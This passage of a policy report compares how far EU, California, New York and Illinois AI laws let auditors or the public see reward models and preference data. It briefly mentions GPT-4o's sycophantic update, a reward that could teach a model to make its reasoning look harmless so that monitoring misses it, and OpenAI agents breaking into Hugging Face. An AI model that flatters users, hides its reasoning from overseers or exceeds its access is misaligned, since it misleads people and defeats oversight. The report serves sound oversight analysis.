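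The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At level 1, the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. At level 2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't deliberately deceiving anyone. Level 3 should catch most concealment and requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. Level 4 is meant to work even if the company takes every opportunity to cheat, but was not feasible when the scale appeared.

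The scale's designers recommend level 1 for all leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The Hugging Face investigation doesn't match any one level. It was shorter than a level 1 audit and gave no access to the main model, but it provided raw transcripts, which level 1 doesn't usually include. A scoring audit could start at level 1 with little preparation. Data inspections and process reviews belong at level 2 or above, because they depend on training data, logs and decision records.

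## What current law requires developers to disclose or open to audit

None of the main AI laws in the European Union, California, New York or Illinois mentions reward models or preference datasets. Some cover them indirectly by requiring information about training data or the aims of training.

| Law | What it could reveal about reward signals | Who sees it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | What the model is designed to optimise for; descriptions of the training data and alignment | Officials, on request | August 2025 |
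| EU AI Act, public summary | Broad categories of training data | Everyone | August 2025 |
| California AB 2013 | A summary of the datasets, including the types of labels | Everyone | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Nothing specific | Everyone (safety frameworks and reports); officials (incident reports) | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Nothing specific | As in California | January 2027 |
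| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever an auditor reasonably needs to check compliance | The auditor; everyone else sees a redacted report | Audits from January 2028 |

### The European Union's documentation duties

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the training methods, the main design choices and "what the model is designed to optimise for". No other law discussed here comes as close to requiring a description of the reward.

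A full answer for a chat assistant would include each reward signal and its weight. But the annex doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and all its listed requirements vary with the model's size and risk. A provider might write only that it trained the model to give answers people find helpful and safe, which would have described GPT-4o equally well before and after its sycophantic update in 2025.

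The documentation must also describe the type and origin of the training data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained and selected them, and how it looked for biases. Preference pairs count as training data. Providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning. However, the annex requires only descriptions, so a provider can comply without handing over any preference pairs or scores.

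Providers must give the documentation on request to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, and to national authorities. Companies that build products on a model receive a shorter version. Annex XII of the EU AI Act entitles them to know the type and origin of the training data, but not what the model is designed to optimise for.

The public gets only a summary of the training content. The Commission's July 2025 template for this summary covers all stages of training, including alignment, so preference data belong in it. But the template sorts data by source, such as public datasets, scraped websites, users and synthetic data. A reader might learn that a company trained on its users' data, but not whether it used their thumbs-up ratings as a reward.

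Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model if that information is insufficient or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. These powers have applied since August 2026.

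Article 92 less clearly covers reward models, because it gives access to the general-purpose model under investigation, and a provider could argue that its reward model is a separate model. The Commission could instead request scores or training records under Article 91 if it needed them to check compliance. Outside researchers can't use either power, although the Act's panel of independent scientific experts can ask the Commission to request information.

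The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The postponement doesn't delay the documentation duties for general-purpose models, because these are a separate category from high-risk systems such as software for screening job applicants.

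### "Appropriate" access under the Code of Practice

Providers can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. In its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories commit to drawing up the model documentation and keeping it up to date. The code also commits them to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

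The code leaves open what this means in practice. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can refer to best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. They match these three standards to their own three access levels, but their interpretation does not bind the Commission.

"Best practice" is a weak standard for reward signals because it depends on what companies already do. If no company lets outsiders score text with its private reward model, a company that refuses can say it is following best practice. The code's evaluations also concern systemic risks from the finished model, so an evaluator who wanted to examine a reward signal would have to explain how it contributed to such a risk, for example by rewarding the model for hiding its reasoning.

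### California's training-data law

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data since 1 January 2026. Training includes fine-tuning, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, 2024). The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, any cleaning, and whether the data include personal information. For labelled datasets, the developer must describe the types of labels.

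Whether the law covers a preference dataset could depend on how the developer uses it. Pairs used for DPO are clearly training data for the assistant. Pairs used only to train a reward model are probably covered too, because the law requires a summary of the datasets used in the system's "development", a broader word than training. A developer could still argue that those pairs never trained the generative system.

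California's AB 2013 defines generative AI by its ability to produce content such as text or images, so it seems not to cover a reward model released on its own. Skywork's second-generation reward models produce only scores, so the law would probably not require Skywork to describe the 26 million pairs used to train them, even if Skywork offered the models to Californians.

The summaries published so far contain little that an auditor could use. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic name no specific datasets and list only general categories, including data from users and human evaluators. According to Anthropic's separate notice on model training, human reviewers judge several answers to a prompt on criteria such as quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Neither the summaries nor the notice disclose who the reviewers are, how often they agree or what instructions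 they follow.

California's AB 2013 requires a "high-level" summary but doesn't define "high-level", and it has no compliance mechanism of its own, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). In *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), the newsletter Popular AI identifies the state's Unfair Competition Law as the likely way to enforce AB 2013.

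### Safety frameworks in California and New York

SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, applies to those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with each new model, including summaries of their risk assessments and how much outside evaluators took part.

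AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) counts the computing power used for reinforcement learning towards the threshold, but doesn't require developers to report what that training rewarded. It also defines "catastrophic" narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed causes. Most of the flaws auditors have found in public reward models, from length bias to unequal treatment of dialects, have no obvious connection to such incidents.

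Incident reports are unlikely to fill the gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, within 15 days. Goyal and colleagues note that even the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger mandatory reporting. A reward that made a chatbot flatter millions of people would normally not trigger it either.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has nearly the same requirements. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their framework, and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Lawmakers dropped an earlier plan for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The regulator may still consider further reporting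 or publication rules, so New York could in principle require more information about training without a new law.

### What an Illinois auditor could demand

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year begin on 1 January 2028.

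The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. These could include reward data, but only if the auditor needs it to check compliance with the Act's section on safety frameworks. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) also describes the audit as limited to that section.

The section requires a developer to follow its own framework, so what the auditor can ask to see depends heavily on what the developer has promised. Suppose a framework states that the company relies on a model's written reasoning to detect dangerous behaviour, and so never rewards the model for making that reasoning look harmless. To check this, the auditor would need to know which reward signals scored the reasoning, and could reasonably ask for the rubrics and a sample of training records. If the framework promises only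 to test each model's knowledge of biological weapons, the auditor needs the test results and has no obvious reason to see any preference pairs.

A developer can therefore keep its reward signals out of the audit by promising nothing about them. But the same section bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, including statements made outside the framework. If a company publicly claimed that its training had made a model safe from some catastrophic misuse, an auditor could argue that checking the claim required the training records. The developer might disagree about what is "reasonably necessary", and the section has no procedure for resolving the dispute.

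The developer can also require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who reads documents can work under these rules more easily than one who has to analyse thousands of scores, because the analysis would require a computer on site and permission to take the statistics away.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the findings. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same version to state officials. Officials can request further access, but the developer may still redact trade secrets. The report must describe the kind of information the auditor reviewed, so readers should learn whether the audit included any reward data, unless the developer redacts that part.

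Developers that do not follow their own framework face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If Congress passes a similar law, Illinois can accept compliance with the federal law instead, but only if that law also requires independent audits.

### Trade secrets, privacy and terms of service

The three state safety laws let developers redact trade secrets from what they publish. AB 2013 has no such exception, and xAI is challenging it in court. According to Hattingh's commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, xAI argues that the law would force it to disclose trade secrets and destroy their value. The company also argues that even a partial list of its data sources could show rivals which data to collect, and that the law violates its freedom of speech.

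California replies that the law requires only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI and found the company's trade-secret claim too abstract, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November but had not published a decision by 28 November, and the duty to publish remains in force.

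Companies would have a stronger objection to a law that required them to publish their rubrics or the weights of their reward signals, because these are specific, valuable and easy to copy. The objection would be weaker if they only had to show this material to an auditor bound by confidentiality, but then other researchers couldn't check the auditor's conclusions.

Sharing preference data also raises privacy problems. Consistency checks require annotator identifiers, which generally remain personal data under EU law for a company that can link them to names. The company can replace these identifiers with random codes before sharing the labels. But users' prompts can also contain private details, so the company would also have to filter the text or keep it on its own machines.

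Terms of service can restrict even an auditor who uses only the public assistant. Companies often prohibit reverse engineering, which could include trying to reconstruct a reward from an assistant's answers. They can close the accounts of people who break the rules. The whistleblower protections in the Illinois law cover certain employees of the developer, not outside researchers who lose their accounts.

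### The 2023 disclosure list

In their 2023 paper on the problems of RLHF, Casper and colleagues listed what developers should disclose about training from human feedback. The table compares the main items with current law.

| Item on the list | EU AI Act | AB 2013 | SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Yes | Summary | No |
| How the developer selected and trained annotators | Not named | No | No |
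| How it chose the examples they judged | Partly, under data selection | No | No |
| Type of feedback, such as comparisons or ratings | Partly, under type of data | Partly, under types of labels | No |
| Quality checks and agreement between annotators | Partly, under checks for unsuitable data | Only any cleaning, and its purpose | No |
| How the reward model was fitted, and how it handles disagreement | Arguably, under training techniques | No | No |
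| Tests of the reward model | Not named | No | No |
| Tests of the trained model | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Internal and external audits | Adversarial testing, for models with systemic risk | No | Extent of outside evaluation; in Illinois, also a redacted audit report |
| Expected risks and plans for handling failures | Yes, for models with systemic risk | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks |

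The laws are strongest on the first item and the last three, which would apply to almost any AI model, and weakest on the items specific to human feedback. Apart from the public summary of training content, most of the EU entries refer to documents that only officials can request. Outsiders who want to know how a company chose its annotators, or whether anyone tested its reward model for bias, still depend on what the company decides to publish.
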